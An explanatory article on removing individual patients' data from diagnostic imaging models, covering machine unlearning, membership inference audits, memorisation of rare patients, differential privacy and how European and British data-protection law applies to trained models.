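# Removing individual patients' data from clinical imaging models without losing diagnostic skill

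## What does it mean to remove a patient from an imaging model?

A diagnostic imaging model is a computer program that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, and returns the probability that the patient has a particular disease. Developers train these models on scans from many thousands of past patients. Some of those patients later ask a hospital to delete their data, or withdraw their consent to research, and by then the model may already be in use. Deleting the scans does not change what the model learned from them. Machine unlearning changes the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the patient's scans.

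Removing a patient from an imaging model means removing whatever the model could have learned only from that patient. After a successful removal, the model will usually still read that patient's scans correctly, as a model that never saw the patient would, because it learned what the disease looks like from everyone else.

### How a patient's scans shape the model

*Unleashing the potential of AI for pathology* (Asif, Rajpoot and colleagues, 2023) divides building a diagnostic model into five stages. Developers formulate the problem, assemble separate image sets for training, validation and testing, train the model and pick the best version on the validation set, measure that version's performance on the test set, and deploy it. The paper is about tissue slides, but chest X-ray models go through the same stages. Only the training images directly set the model's weights, the numbers (often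 millions of them) that determine how it turns pixels into a probability.

*CheXpert* (2019), a well-known public dataset, contains 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients. Its makers wrote a program to extract labels for 14 findings from the radiologists' reports. *SHAMSUL* (2023), a study that used the images, notes that the hospital waived individual consent because the data was de-identified, and that the dataset has no mechanism for removing a patient.

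The example from here on is a hypothetical model of about that size. A hospital group trains a pneumonia classifier on 200,000 chest X-rays from 60,000 patients. One patient, who contributed six of the images, withdraws after the classifier is in use.

During training, the software shows the classifier a small batch of X-rays, compares each predicted probability with the label, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error:

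new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient of the error)

Training adjusts the model's weights after each batch of images and goes through the whole collection many times. Whenever a batch includes one of the patient's six X-rays, that image affects the adjustment. The next batch starts from the altered weights, so later adjustments also depend a little on the patient, even when they use other people's scans. No particular group of weights corresponds to the patient, and nobody can simply subtract the six images afterwards. *Survey: Leakage and Privacy at Inference Time* (2021) describes the difficulty as overlapping traces.

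Six images are only 0.003% of the training set, but the same survey points out that records differ in how much unique information they carry. A routine healthy chest probably adds very little to what the classifier learned from other patients, while a rare disease or unusual anatomy may add a good deal.

### Where the data is when the patient withdraws

By the time the patient withdraws, their data or its influence is in at least four places. The hospital archive holds the original scans as part of the medical record. The training set holds labeled copies, usually smaller and without names. Those copies influenced the model's weights during training. Their influence is also in other versions of the model, including installations at other hospitals, older versions that engineers keep in case an update fails, and models that another team has adapted to a different disease.

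Deletion at one of these places does not spread to the rest. *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) points out that taking a person out of a database may keep their influence out of future models but leaves it in existing ones. Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI*, add that removal has to reach the raw data, every model version and all downstream services, and that most health systems lack the tools to trace data that far. Even deleting from the training set can be difficult, because developers who removed the names and kept no key may be unable to tell which six images to delete.

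UK Biobank, a British research collection with half a million participants, has separate policies for data files and trained models. *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* describes a procedure that became compulsory on its research platform on 1 April 2026. Researchers lose access to shared files that contain a withdrawn participant's data, and to their project's database, until they complete an update. Trained models come under *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, which requires researchers to return the weights they derived from participants' data so that other researchers can use them. Researchers may also pass a trained model to third parties, unless it could reproduce participants' records or something equivalent. Many people may therefore hold weights trained partly on a withdrawn participant's data, and neither document sets out a way to recall them. UK LLC,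 another custodian of British research data, currently lets no AI model leave its secure environment, which heavily restricts research but leaves fewer places to search for affected models.

### From a withdrawal email to a definition

The term "machine unlearning" comes from an early proposal for a "forgetting system", which the 2021 survey describes. Its algorithm learned from a small number of sums over the data instead of from each record separately. To forget a record, the system could subtract that record's contribution from the sums and update the model with little computation.

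UK Biobank emailed a research team to say that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. By then, researchers had trained thousands of models on the collection. In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) reproduced the email and asked what deletion should mean for a model whose training involves chance. Training the pneumonia classifier twice on the same images gives two slightly different models, because the software typically picks the starting weights and the order of the images at random. Retraining without a patient's images can likewise give different models, so there is no single correct model that deletion should produce.

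Their answer compares probability distributions. Let D be the training data, A the training procedure and A(D) the resulting model. Ginart and colleagues define deletion for a single data point; for a patient with several images, let F stand for all of them. A procedure R then deletes F if

R(D, A(D), F) has the same distribution as A(D without F).

In words, the edited model must be one that retraining without the patient could equally well have produced, with the same probability.

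The example supplies the terms. The *forget set*, F, is the patient's six images and their labels. The *retain set* is what stays, 199,994 images from 59,999 patients. The *retrained reference* is a model trained from scratch on the retain set only, and it is the standard for judging every removal method. *Exact unlearning* retrains all or the affected part of the model without the forget set. *Approximate unlearning* adjusts the existing weights and comes without a guarantee that the result matches the retrained reference. (Ginart and colleagues also sketched a stricter kind of approximation, with a proven limit on the distance between the two distributions. Porter and colleagues report that such guarantees are still mostly available for simpler models than the deep networks common in imaging.)

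Retraining always satisfies the definition, but it takes a lot of computation. Ginart and colleagues showed that deletion can take far less for *k*-means, a method that sorts records into groups and stores the centre of each group. One of their two algorithms rounds the centres to a grid. Removing one person from a large group seldom moves its centre to another grid point, and the software retrains only when the removal would change the rounded centre. Across six datasets, their algorithms made deletion more than 100 times as efficient on average. Deletion is much harder for an image classifier because its weights are not simple averages over patients. The definition was easier to apply to other models than the algorithms were, and *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) soon used it in a formal account of the legal right.

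### Measuring against the retrained reference

A model can do well on the forget set without having been trained on it, so checking whether the model fails there is the wrong test of removal. In *Lethe*, Chen and Shu (2026) trained a model to outline skin lesions, using images divided among simulated hospitals, then retrained it without one hospital's images. They measured performance by the Dice score, the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's, from 0 to 1. On the excluded hospital's images, the original model scored 0.860, and the retrained model, which was never trained on them, scored 0.864.

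A removal method that pushed this score towards zero would have damaged the model and missed the target. The target is sometimes lower, however. When Chen and Shu repeated the exercise with a model that answers questions about radiology images, retraining cut accuracy on the departed site's data from 0.49 to 0.24. Much of the original model's accuracy on that data had come from training on the site's data, so a good removal method should produce a similar drop in this case.

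Including a single patient among 60,000 in the training data will rarely change whether a model's answers are right or wrong. It is more likely to change the model's confidence. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) compared models trained with and without a given patient in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*. They found that the predicted probabilities for that patient's later records differed little on average, but by more than 70 percentage points in some cases.

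Studies therefore commonly use two measures. The first, *diagnostic AUC*, is the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1.0 is perfect, and 0.9 means the model ranks nine in ten such pairs correctly. A hospital can use AUC to check whether the classifier still works after the removal, but because AUC averages over thousands of test cases, it cannot show whether six images left a trace in the model.

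Researchers use a *membership inference attack* to try to tell from a model's outputs whether a given person's data was in the training set. For example, an attacker who has one of the patient's X-rays can submit it to the classifier. If the classifier returns 0.99 where models that never saw the image tend to return about 0.90, the extra confidence suggests that the image was in the training set. *Attack AUC* scores these guesses over many people the way diagnostic AUC scores diagnoses, and 0.5 means that the attack does no better than chance.

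A successful attack does not recover the scan, and for the pneumonia classifier it might reveal only that someone once had a chest X-ray at a certain hospital. But *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) points out that inclusion alone can be sensitive when everyone in the training set has the same condition. For example, learning that someone is in a dataset made up only of cancer patients reveals their diagnosis.

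*Differential privacy* addresses the same leak in advance by adding noise during training, so that any one record has a mathematically limited effect on the finished model. The limit may apply to each image or to each patient. The choice matters because six images from one patient can together have a larger effect than the limit allows for each image. Differential privacy is different from deletion. Ginart and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that publishes its whole dataset. It could support deletion by publishing the dataset again without the person, but it would protect nobody's privacy.

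### Four reasons to remove data

An organisation may have to consider removal for four reasons, which differ in who makes the decision, how large the forget set is and what anyone promised the patient.

A patient may make an *erasure request* under data-protection law, in which case the forget set is small (six images in the example). According to Porter and colleagues, it is legally untested whether the European right to erasure extends to a model's weights.

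*Withdrawal of research consent* depends first on what the study told its participants. UK Biobank offers three options. "No further contact" and "no further access" let researchers keep using the data they already have, and only "no further use" commits UK Biobank to destroying it. Our Future Health, a British research programme, limits even full withdrawal. Its *How can I leave the programme?* tells participants that it cannot remove their data from research that has already started, or from datasets prepared for release before they left. Asif and colleagues interpret the right to withdraw more broadly and think it may require removing a person's data from every model trained on it. A participant who accepted Our Future Health's terms would have some trouble arguing that the programme had promised that much.

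The third case is *a hospital leaving a collaboration*. Many imaging models come from federated learning, in which hospitals train one shared model while each keeps its own images. When a hospital leaves, the forget set is everything it contributed, perhaps tens of thousands of scans, even if none of its patients asked for removal. The remaining partners never held those scans, so they may have to remove the influence of data they cannot access. If only that hospital contributed cases of some disease, the shared model may lose its ability to recognise that disease.

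Finally, an organisation may discover *data used without permission*, where permission was missing from the start or did not cover this use. Weill Cornell Medicine, an academic medical institution in New York, published a notice of such an incident on 5 November 2026, having learned of it on 6 September. Stempniak reported in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that unnamed individuals had entered radiology patients' information into AI tools without the patients' permission and against the institution's privacy policies.

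The information included medical record numbers, the accession numbers that identify imaging exams, dates and times of service, and the names of facilities and healthcare providers. It also included clinical details such as diagnoses, treatment plans and past procedures. It did not include patients' names, addresses, telephone numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers or financial details. Weill Cornell said it had found no evidence that unauthorised people accessed the information or that anyone misused it. The institution suspended the research and asked for all the data involved to be deleted.

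The notice does not show that the incident affected any diagnostic model in clinical use. Stempniak writes only that the tools processed the information "using machine learning" and does not say whether any of them learned from it. If one did, deleting the files would not remove what it had learned.

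## Do diagnostic imaging models remember individual patients?

Diagnostic imaging models retain measurable traces of some patients, though for most patients the trace is too faint to detect. Researchers call this trace *memorisation* and define it as the change in a model's output for a record caused by including that record in training. If the pneumonia classifier returns 0.99 for one of the withdrawn patient's X-rays, but would have returned 0.90 without training on it, the difference is due to memorisation. The classifier can memorise an X-ray in this sense without storing anything that resembles the image.

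*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) is one of the first audits to measure privacy risk for individual patients. In every dataset, an attacker could detect with high reliability that a small group of patients were in the training data, even where the attack seemed to fail on average.

### Measuring one patient at a time

Earlier audits usually trained one model, attacked it with every record in the dataset and reported a single attack AUC, which describes the average record. To measure one patient's exposure, an auditor needs many models trained with that patient's data and many trained without it.

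Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on each of seven datasets, five of which consisted of images. Each model was trained on a random half of the patients, so each patient's records were used to train 100 models and left out of training for the other 100.

| Dataset | Type of record | Records | Patients | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 224,313 | 64,539 | 14 chest findings |
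| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 | 14 chest findings |
| EMBED | Mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 | Breast density |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | Skin photographs | 16,523 | Unknown | Benign, malignant or not a tumour |
| FairVision | Images of the retina | 28,542 | 28,542 | Eye diseases and their stages |
| PTB-XL | Electrocardiograms | 21,799 | 18,869 | Heart conditions |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Emergency department records | 418,007 | 201,213 | Admission to hospital |

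The researchers drew the random halves by patient, so each model trained on all of a patient's images or none. In early trials they drew single records instead, which underestimated the attack's strength for patients with several similar records. A model trained on five of the withdrawn patient's six X-rays is a poor stand-in for one trained on none of them.

The basic models were small, with about 1.5 million weights. Overfitted models, which fit their training images so closely that they do worse on new ones, are easier to attack, so the researchers took steps to prevent overfitting. On unseen X-rays, the CheXpert models reached an average diagnostic AUC of 0.892 across five conditions. Poor training is therefore unlikely to explain the audit's findings.

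### The attack AUC of a single patient

For each image, the auditor collects the confidence that each of the 200 models places in the correct label. A confidence of *p* becomes the score ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1 so that the scores roughly follow a bell curve. The 100 models trained on the image give one mean and variance (mean_in and var_in), and the 100 others give another (mean_out and var_out). Then

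attack AUC = Φ((mean_in − mean_out) / √(var_in + var_out))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, that lies below z.

The formula follows from the definition of AUC. Attack AUC is the chance that a score from a model trained on the image exceeds a score from a model that never saw it. If both scores are normally distributed, so is their difference. Its mean is mean_in − mean_out and its variance is var_in + var_out, and the formula gives the chance that the difference is above zero.

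In this example, two patients from the pneumonia classifier each have both variances equal to 1. The first patient has a routine chest. Models trained on that patient's X-ray give it a mean score of 3.0, and models trained without it give 2.8, which correspond to probabilities of about 95% and 94%. The second patient has unusual anatomy, and the corresponding means are 3.0 and 0.5, or about 95% and 62%.

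Routine chest: Φ((3.0 − 2.8) / √2) = Φ(0.14) ≈ 0.56

Unusual anatomy: Φ((3.0 − 0.5) / √2) = Φ(1.77) ≈ 0.96

An attacker can do little better than guess about the patient with the routine chest, but will usually be right about the patient with unusual anatomy. If 99 patients have routine chests and one has unusual anatomy, the average attack AUC is 0.560, compared with 0.556 if all 100 were routine. Someone who saw only the average would miss the exposed patient. The standard audit pools all the scores instead of averaging individual AUCs, but it has the same weakness. Knolle and colleagues found pooled results close to chance in datasets where some individual patients had scores near 1.0.

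A patient with several images is given the highest of their scores, because recognising one image is enough to show that the patient was in the training set. Since the scores are noisy, having more images tends to raise that highest score by chance. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) measured this effect on chest X-rays by assigning training membership at random, so that there was nothing to detect, and 1% of patients still scored above about 0.61. By that standard, the score of 0.56 for the patient with the routine chest could easily be noise, but 0.96 could not. The paper also found that patients with many images appeared more exposed largely because of this effect, so the withdrawn patient's six X-rays do not by themselves make that patient easy to detect.

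The formula's scores are probably also somewhat too high. In *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026), Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues point out that models trained on random halves of one fixed pool share many of their training records. These models differ less than models trained on fresh data would, so the measured variances are too small and the attack AUC is too high.

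Jälkö and colleagues' simplest correction for training on halves doubles both variances. It would lower the score from 0.96 to about 0.89 for the patient with unusual anatomy, and from 0.56 to 0.54 for the patient with the routine chest. The correction can overshoot because part of the variance comes from chance in the training procedure, which is unrelated to the pool. They tested it on census records, everyday photographs and tissue slides, but not on the datasets in the patient audit. If it also holds for those datasets, fewer patients would pass a high threshold such as 0.95, but the most exposed patients would still score far above the rest.

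### Attacking two public models

The audit measures how much a well-equipped attacker can learn from a model. Knolle and colleagues also tried an attack that takes fewer resources on two chest X-ray models from TorchXRayVision, a public software library. One was trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR.

To judge whether a model is unusually confident about an X-ray, an attacker needs a reference model that never trained on it. The researchers used an existing model from the same library, trained on a third dataset called PadChest, so they did not have to train anything themselves. The calculations can run on an ordinary computer. They tested both target models on 25,000 X-rays from CheXpert and 25,000 from MIMIC-CXR. For each model, the images from its own dataset counted as training data and the images from the other dataset counted as outsiders.

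The attack AUC was 0.61 for the CheXpert model and 0.65 for the MIMIC-CXR model. An AUC of 0.65 means the attack ranks a training image above an outside image about two times in three, which is clearly better than chance but far from proof that any one patient's images were in the training data. The training and outside images came from different hospitals, so some of the attack's success may reflect differences between the hospitals' images. A real attacker could also exploit these differences, but they make the two AUCs hard to compare with results from tests that randomly split one dataset in half.

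Federated learning does not prevent the attack, because the attack needs only the finished model's predictions. Even if a hospital keeps its images on its own computers throughout training, outsiders may still be able to detect some of its patients in the shared model.

### Larger models expose more patients

Knolle and colleagues trained progressively larger models on Fitzpatrick 17k, the skin dataset, and counted the patients with an attack AUC of 0.95 or above. A small network had no patients above this threshold, and a larger network of the same type had 1 in 10,000. A vision transformer, a newer and much larger design, had 1 in 1,000 with images of 64 by 64 pixels and 1 in 10 with images of 128 by 128 pixels. Diagnostic performance also improved across this series.

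The figure of 1 in 10 counts images, not patients, because Fitzpatrick 17k has no patient identifiers and the researchers treated every image as a different patient. The two transformer results come from the same design at different image sizes, so the number of weights alone probably does not explain the hundredfold difference between them. On the much larger CheXpert dataset, exposure also grew with model size but stayed lower, and the transformers were worse at diagnosis than the smaller networks.

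Except in such comparisons, the researchers shrank all images to 64 by 64 pixels to save computing time. X-rays that coarse are unusable for a radiologist, and clinical models generally use finer images. The skin results suggest that finer images may expose more patients, but those results come from one dataset and one model design.

Size is also only part of the explanation. Askari and Golnari used the same formula on chest X-ray models built differently. They took large, ready-made image models, which turn an X-ray into a list of several hundred numbers, and left them unchanged. They then trained small classifiers on top of these models, using 10,500 patients from each of two datasets, and tested whether the classifiers revealed which patients were in their training data.

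With a ready-made model called RAD-DINO and X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, the attack reached an AUC of 0.9 or above for 1.5% of patients when the classifier was of the simplest type, and for 16.8% when it was a small neural network. The two classifiers had almost the same diagnostic AUC, at 0.799 and 0.804 respectively. On CheXpert the shares were 1.4% and 59.6%, but RAD-DINO had been trained on CheXpert images, so Askari and Golnari treat those results as an upper bound. Shorter training also reduced the leak. An organisation can therefore learn little from its classifier's accuracy about how many patients the classifier exposes.

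### Why rare patients leave stronger traces

Knolle and colleagues identified the most exposed patients as the 1% of records with the highest attack AUC and compared them with the whole dataset. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common in this group as in the whole dataset, and those showing extremely dense breasts were more than eight times as common. The models had learned only to predict breast density and never received any information about tumours, so a tumour label cannot explain the exposure of the suspicious mammograms.

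In the emergency department records, patients insured through Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes, appeared among the most exposed more than twice as often as expected. Black patients appeared 31% more often than expected, and patients with cancer 18% more often. Across the datasets, the over-represented groups were mostly small, but group size was only weakly to moderately linked to exposure. Askari and Golnari found that patients whose X-rays resembled few others in the dataset were more exposed too. How clearly the X-rays encoded a patient's sex, race or age explained almost none of the differences in exposure.

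Models probably remember rare cases because they have no other way to learn them. Suppose that only one of a pneumonia classifier's training images shows a heart on the right side. The classifier can learn to read such a chest only from that image, whereas it can learn to read an ordinary chest from thousands of images. Its output for the rare image will therefore depend heavily on whether that image was in the training set, which is what a membership inference attack detects.

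A developer could try to prevent this by making the classifier ignore one-off cases, but it would then fail many future patients. Ignoring any single case would barely reduce accuracy, but medical data has a *long tail*, meaning many conditions and body types that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of patients. The training procedure also can't reliably distinguish one-off cases that will help a future patient from those that are merely odd or mislabeled, so a classifier that fits the useful ones will usually fit some of the others as well.

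Knolle and colleagues take this argument from the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, who theorized that a model must fit atypical records to reach the best possible accuracy on long-tailed data. They conclude that some trade-off between privacy and performance is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases.

The RAD-DINO results suggest that developers can avoid much memorisation before they reach that trade-off, since the simplest classifier leaked far less at nearly the same diagnostic AUC. However, an average AUC could hide the loss that the theory predicts on rare cases. The theory also implies a difficulty for the hospital group, since the patients with the most reason to want their data removed are often those whose data is hardest to replace.

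### What an attacker learns

Georgios Kaissis, one of the audit's senior researchers, said in the Technical University of Munich's statement *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026) that an attacker needs access to the model, a record of the person in question (perhaps from a cyberattack) and computers running models trained on similar data. The need for a record limits the damage, because someone who already has a patient's chest X-ray has usually learned more from it than the attack will add.

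*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), a study of models trained on health records, raises a similar objection, arguing that detecting membership is not a privacy risk in itself, especially when the training data carries no names. The danger grows, it argues, if an attacker can succeed with much less information about the person. Knolle and colleagues tested attacks with partial information, but only on their two datasets without images. They gave the attacker one of an electrocardiogram's 12 leads, or only basic facts such as a patient's age, sex, complaints and vital signs. The attack generally became weaker, but some patients remained highly exposed. It is unclear how well an attacker could do with part of an image, such as half an X-ray.

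Discovering that a patient's data was used to train a model does the most harm when everyone in the training set has the same disease. Ben Glocker, another of the researchers, told Ntumba, who reported on the audit for Imperial College London, that it may reveal little when the model was trained on a broad population. In the TUM statement, Knolle described a hypothetical former cancer patient who applies for private insurance years after recovering. The insurer learns that the patient's data helped train a tumour model and charges a higher premium, and the patient may never find out why.

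The pneumonia classifier was trained on a broad population, so knowing that a patient's data was used to train it does not reveal a diagnosis. The hospital group should still check whether another team has adapted the model to a narrower group of patients, because knowing that a patient's data was used for that version could reveal one.

### When the patient comes back

Memorisation can also affect a patient's own care, even without an attacker. In their later study of memorisation bias, Knolle and colleagues trained models on patients' earlier records and tested them on the same patients' later ones. They used the MIMIC chest X-rays, the emergency department records and two collections of electrocardiograms, again with 200 models for each dataset.

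When patients returned with a condition that did not appear in their earlier records, models trained on those records missed it more often than models that had never seen the patient, but they did better when the patient's health had not changed. Both results arise because a patient's records resemble each other over the years, so a new record can partly trigger what the model memorised from an old one and pull the prediction towards the patient's earlier state of health. In one collection of electrocardiograms, the effect appeared more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

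The number of additional missed diagnoses was modest. The researchers had deliberately selected later records to include more new conditions than usual, and they tested the models without a doctor who might have caught the errors. The experiment therefore shows that the effect exists and its direction, but not how often it would harm patients in practice. Many patients could be affected, because hospitals often use models on the population that supplied the training data. Germany's breast screening programme, for example, uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now screens.

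If the withdrawn patient remains under the hospital group's care, removal could therefore have a small medical benefit as well as a privacy benefit. The earlier six X-rays would not bias the output of a reference model retrained without them when it is used on the patient's next X-ray.

### Protecting records or protecting patients

Differential privacy weakens both the attack and the bias, but it works much better when it protects whole patients than when it protects single records. Its strength is measured by ε (epsilon), with smaller values meaning stronger protection. Knolle and colleagues applied record-level protection to models for electrocardiograms and mammograms, and the attack became less successful as ε decreased. At ε = 1, the strongest setting they report, some patients still had a higher attack AUC than the guarantee allows for a single record, which can happen when a patient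 contributes several records.

Knolle and colleagues compared record-level and patient-level protection directly in their memorisation-bias experiments on electrocardiograms. With record-level protection at ε = 1, predictions still changed significantly for a substantial share of patients' later records. With patient-level protection, at most two later records were affected in one collection and none in the other, even at much weaker settings.

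Both kinds of protection reduced diagnostic performance. The reduction from patient-level protection was probably overstated, because the researchers achieved that protection by keeping only one record per patient, which discarded most of their training data. Developers also have to choose differential privacy before they build the model, because it adds noise during training. Knolle told Physics World in *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy.

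### Recovering the scan itself

*Reconstruction* would recover a training scan from the model. This is a much more serious breach than a membership inference attack, because the attacker doesn't need to have the scan already.

A diagnostic classifier gives an attacker little information, since it returns only a few probabilities. An attacker can start with random pixels and adjust them until the classifier assigns pneumonia a high probability. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey of such methods, explains that many different images produce the same output. Attackers therefore favor images that look realistic. The result may be a convincing X-ray of pneumonia that does not belong to any patient.

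Researchers have recovered real training images from classifiers, but mostly under conditions that favoured the attacker. *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction* (2024) notes that earlier successes mainly involved small datasets and simple networks that chose between two classes. *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (2024) describes a study in which the attacker already knew every training record except one. These conditions are very different from those of a pneumonia classifier trained on 200,000 X-rays. The results still give an organisation a reason to be more careful with a model's weights than with its predictions, because attackers who have the weights can use methods that don't work through a prediction service.

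Generative models, by contrast, are built to produce images. Hospitals and researchers use them to create synthetic scans, which they hope to share without exposing real patients. Many are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image step by step. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024), Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues trained such models on knee MRI, brain MRI, CT scans of the coronary arteries and chest X-rays. They had each model generate as many scans as it had trained on, then searched the output for copies of its training scans, including rotated and flipped ones.

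On average, the models reproduced 37.2% of their training scans, and 68.7% of the synthetic scans were copies of a real patient's scan. For X-rays, the figures were 32.6% and 54.5%. The researchers counted a synthetic scan as a copy if it resembled a training scan more closely than 95% of training scans resembled their nearest match among other real scans, so a few false alarms are inevitable. A manual check of a sample of 100 X-ray pairs showed that the method had found 83.3% of the copies and correctly cleared 94.2% of the other images. Some MRI copies matched a patient's overall anatomy but lacked the fine detail.

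The training sets were also small, from 242 CT scans to 10,000 X-rays. Dar and colleagues found that more training data, smaller models and training on altered versions of each image all reduced copying, while training for too long increased it. *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (2023) found that diffusion models were much more likely to memorise brain MRI scans and chest X-rays than generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. The researchers had become suspicious when segmentation models trained on synthetic images scored as well as models trained on real ones.

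Removing names does not prevent memorisation, and may even contribute to it. Dutt (2025), in *The Devil is in the Prompts*, looked for the words that most encouraged memorisation in models that generate chest X-rays from text descriptions, and found that traces of de-identification in the text were among the main causes.

None of these copying results shows that a diagnostic classifier can reproduce a scan. They matter to the hospital group if it trained a generator on its archive or added synthetic X-rays to the classifier's training data. One of the synthetic X-rays might be a near copy of the withdrawn patient's, and deleting the six originals and retraining would then leave part of the patient's influence in place.

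### Recognising a patient from a chest X-ray

A network can usually match an unnamed chest X-ray to others of the same patient. In *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature* (2021), Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two X-rays came from the same person. They used a public dataset of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients and tested the network on patients it had never seen. Its AUC was 0.994, and it judged 95.55% of pairs correctly. When the researchers searched the test images for the closest match to a given X-ray, the top result belonged to the same patient more than 99% of the time.

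The network relied mainly on anatomy such as the shape of the lungs and ribs, and it often recognised patients after ten years or more. It also worked on CheXpert, with an AUC of 0.987. *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* (2026) cites a later study by Macpherson and colleagues that used more than a million X-rays, in which the top match was correct 97.6% of the time.

Someone with a named X-ray could use such a network to find the same patient in a supposedly anonymous public dataset and read the diagnoses stored there. One possible defence is to alter the images before publication. In *Deep Learning-based Anonymization of Chest Radiographs* (2022), Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues trained a network to warp X-rays slightly. This cut the AUC of re-identification from 0.818 to 0.577, with little effect on how well a classifier detected disease.

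The matching network recognised patients who were not in its training data, so its success comes from the images, not from memorisation. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) shows the same for models not built to identify people. The study used five ready-made image models to turn brain scans, none of which were in the models' training data, into lists of numbers. By comparing the lists, the researchers could match scans of the same person up to 99% of the time in a group of 69 people, and more than 90% of the time in a group of 150.

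Unlearning cannot prevent this kind of recognition, because a model retrained without the withdrawn patient's data could still turn two of that patient's X-rays into similar lists of numbers. The remedy is to control who can obtain the images and the lists.

Re-identification might even help the hospital group remove a patient's data. If its developers deleted the names from the training set and kept no key, a matching network could compare the patient's X-rays in the hospital archive with the training images and pick out the six that are probably the patient's. Someone would still have to check the matches, because a false match would delete another patient's data and a missed one would leave some of this patient's images in the training set.

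## Does European and British law reach the trained model?

Data-protection law in Europe and Britain applies to a trained model if someone could realistically obtain personal data from it. If nobody could, the model is legally anonymous and patients have no rights over it, though they keep their rights over the scans. The right to erasure may extend to the weights of a model that is not anonymous, but in July 2026 Porter and colleagues called this legally untested. Regulators' published views do not bind a court, though an organisation would be unwise to ignore them.

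The main law is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Britain kept a very similar version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. Both place duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. In the running example, the controller is the hospital group. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so X-rays usually remain personal data after developers replace the names with codes.

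Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain situations, with exceptions. To decide whether the right covers the pneumonia classifier, the hospital group has to establish whether the classifier contains the patient's data, then whether the patient has a ground for erasure, and finally whether an exception applies.

### When is a model anonymous?

In September 2024, the Irish data-protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it does not always do so. Training can leave personal data "absorbed" in the weights, in a mathematical form that looks nothing like the original record, so authorities have to judge each model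 on its own facts.

Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone who has the model itself could extract personal data about anyone in the training data, or that someone could obtain such data, on purpose or by accident, by querying the model.

The authority has to consider all the means that the controller or anyone else, including people without authorised access, is reasonably likely to use to identify patients. It considers the cost and time involved, what else an attacker might know, the available technology and how unusual the training records are. A model that anyone can download has to be more resistant to attack than one that only a few employees can use.

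The controller has to supply the evidence that a model is anonymous. The EDPB lists attacks that a controller could test, including membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction, but warns that passing these tests shows resistance only to the attacks tried. If an authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the anonymisation worked, it may conclude that the controller has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB's analysis does not cover the GDPR's stricter rules on health data, which a hospital has to satisfy separately.

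A membership inference attack can reveal that a named patient's X-ray is in a training set. That is information about the patient, even if it is rarely very revealing, and the EDPB includes membership inference in its discussion of what people can infer from a model. A hospital could still object that the attack doesn't extract anything, because the attacker must already have the scan, but this objection is fairly weak.

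### Testing the pneumonia classifier

The test covers every person in the training data, so a low average attack AUC would not be enough if the classifier exposed even a few patients. The audits of imaging models suggest that it might expose some.

The likelihood of an attack in practice is debatable. Knolle and colleagues' attack on two public models took very little computing power, so the hospital group could not just argue that attacks need too much of it, but the results were far from conclusive about any one patient. The EDPB set no numerical limit, so each authority must decide what attack AUC is low enough.

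On this evidence, the hospital group would struggle to show that the classifier is anonymous if outsiders could download it or see its exact probabilities. The group would have a better case if it kept the classifier on its own network, but it would still have to consider theft and accidental release.

*Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), by France's data-protection authority, CNIL, gives developers there a procedure for applying the test. A developer who used personal data first looks for signs of memorisation. These include rare records, duplicates or near-duplicates, many weights relative to the amount of training data, overfitting and the absence of differential privacy. A single sign may be enough to require attack tests, but a developer who finds none still can't rule out memorisation.

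CNIL gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from patients' location, medical history and habits. Some areas supplied few patients, and an attacker might use the model's scores to learn whether one of those patients has lung cancer. CNIL considers these rare records enough reason to test the model. The pneumonia classifier's training data also includes rare patients, and often several similar X-rays of the same patient. The classifier may also have millions of weights, so it would need testing too.

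CNIL suggests removing rare records from the training data or smoothing them out, which could make a diagnostic model less accurate for future patients with unusual chests.

CNIL also accepts that *using* a model may fall outside the GDPR, even if the model contains personal data, when the surrounding software reliably prevents users from extracting that data. For example, the hospital group could keep the weights on its own servers and show doctors a broad category such as "pneumonia likely" instead of a score such as 0.99. CNIL requires attack tests on the whole system in every such case. The organisation that holds the weights would still have to treat the model itself as personal data.

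### Is this patient's data in the model?

A model can fail the anonymity test because it exposes someone other than the patient who requested erasure, so the hospital group also has to ask whether the model contains that patient's data.

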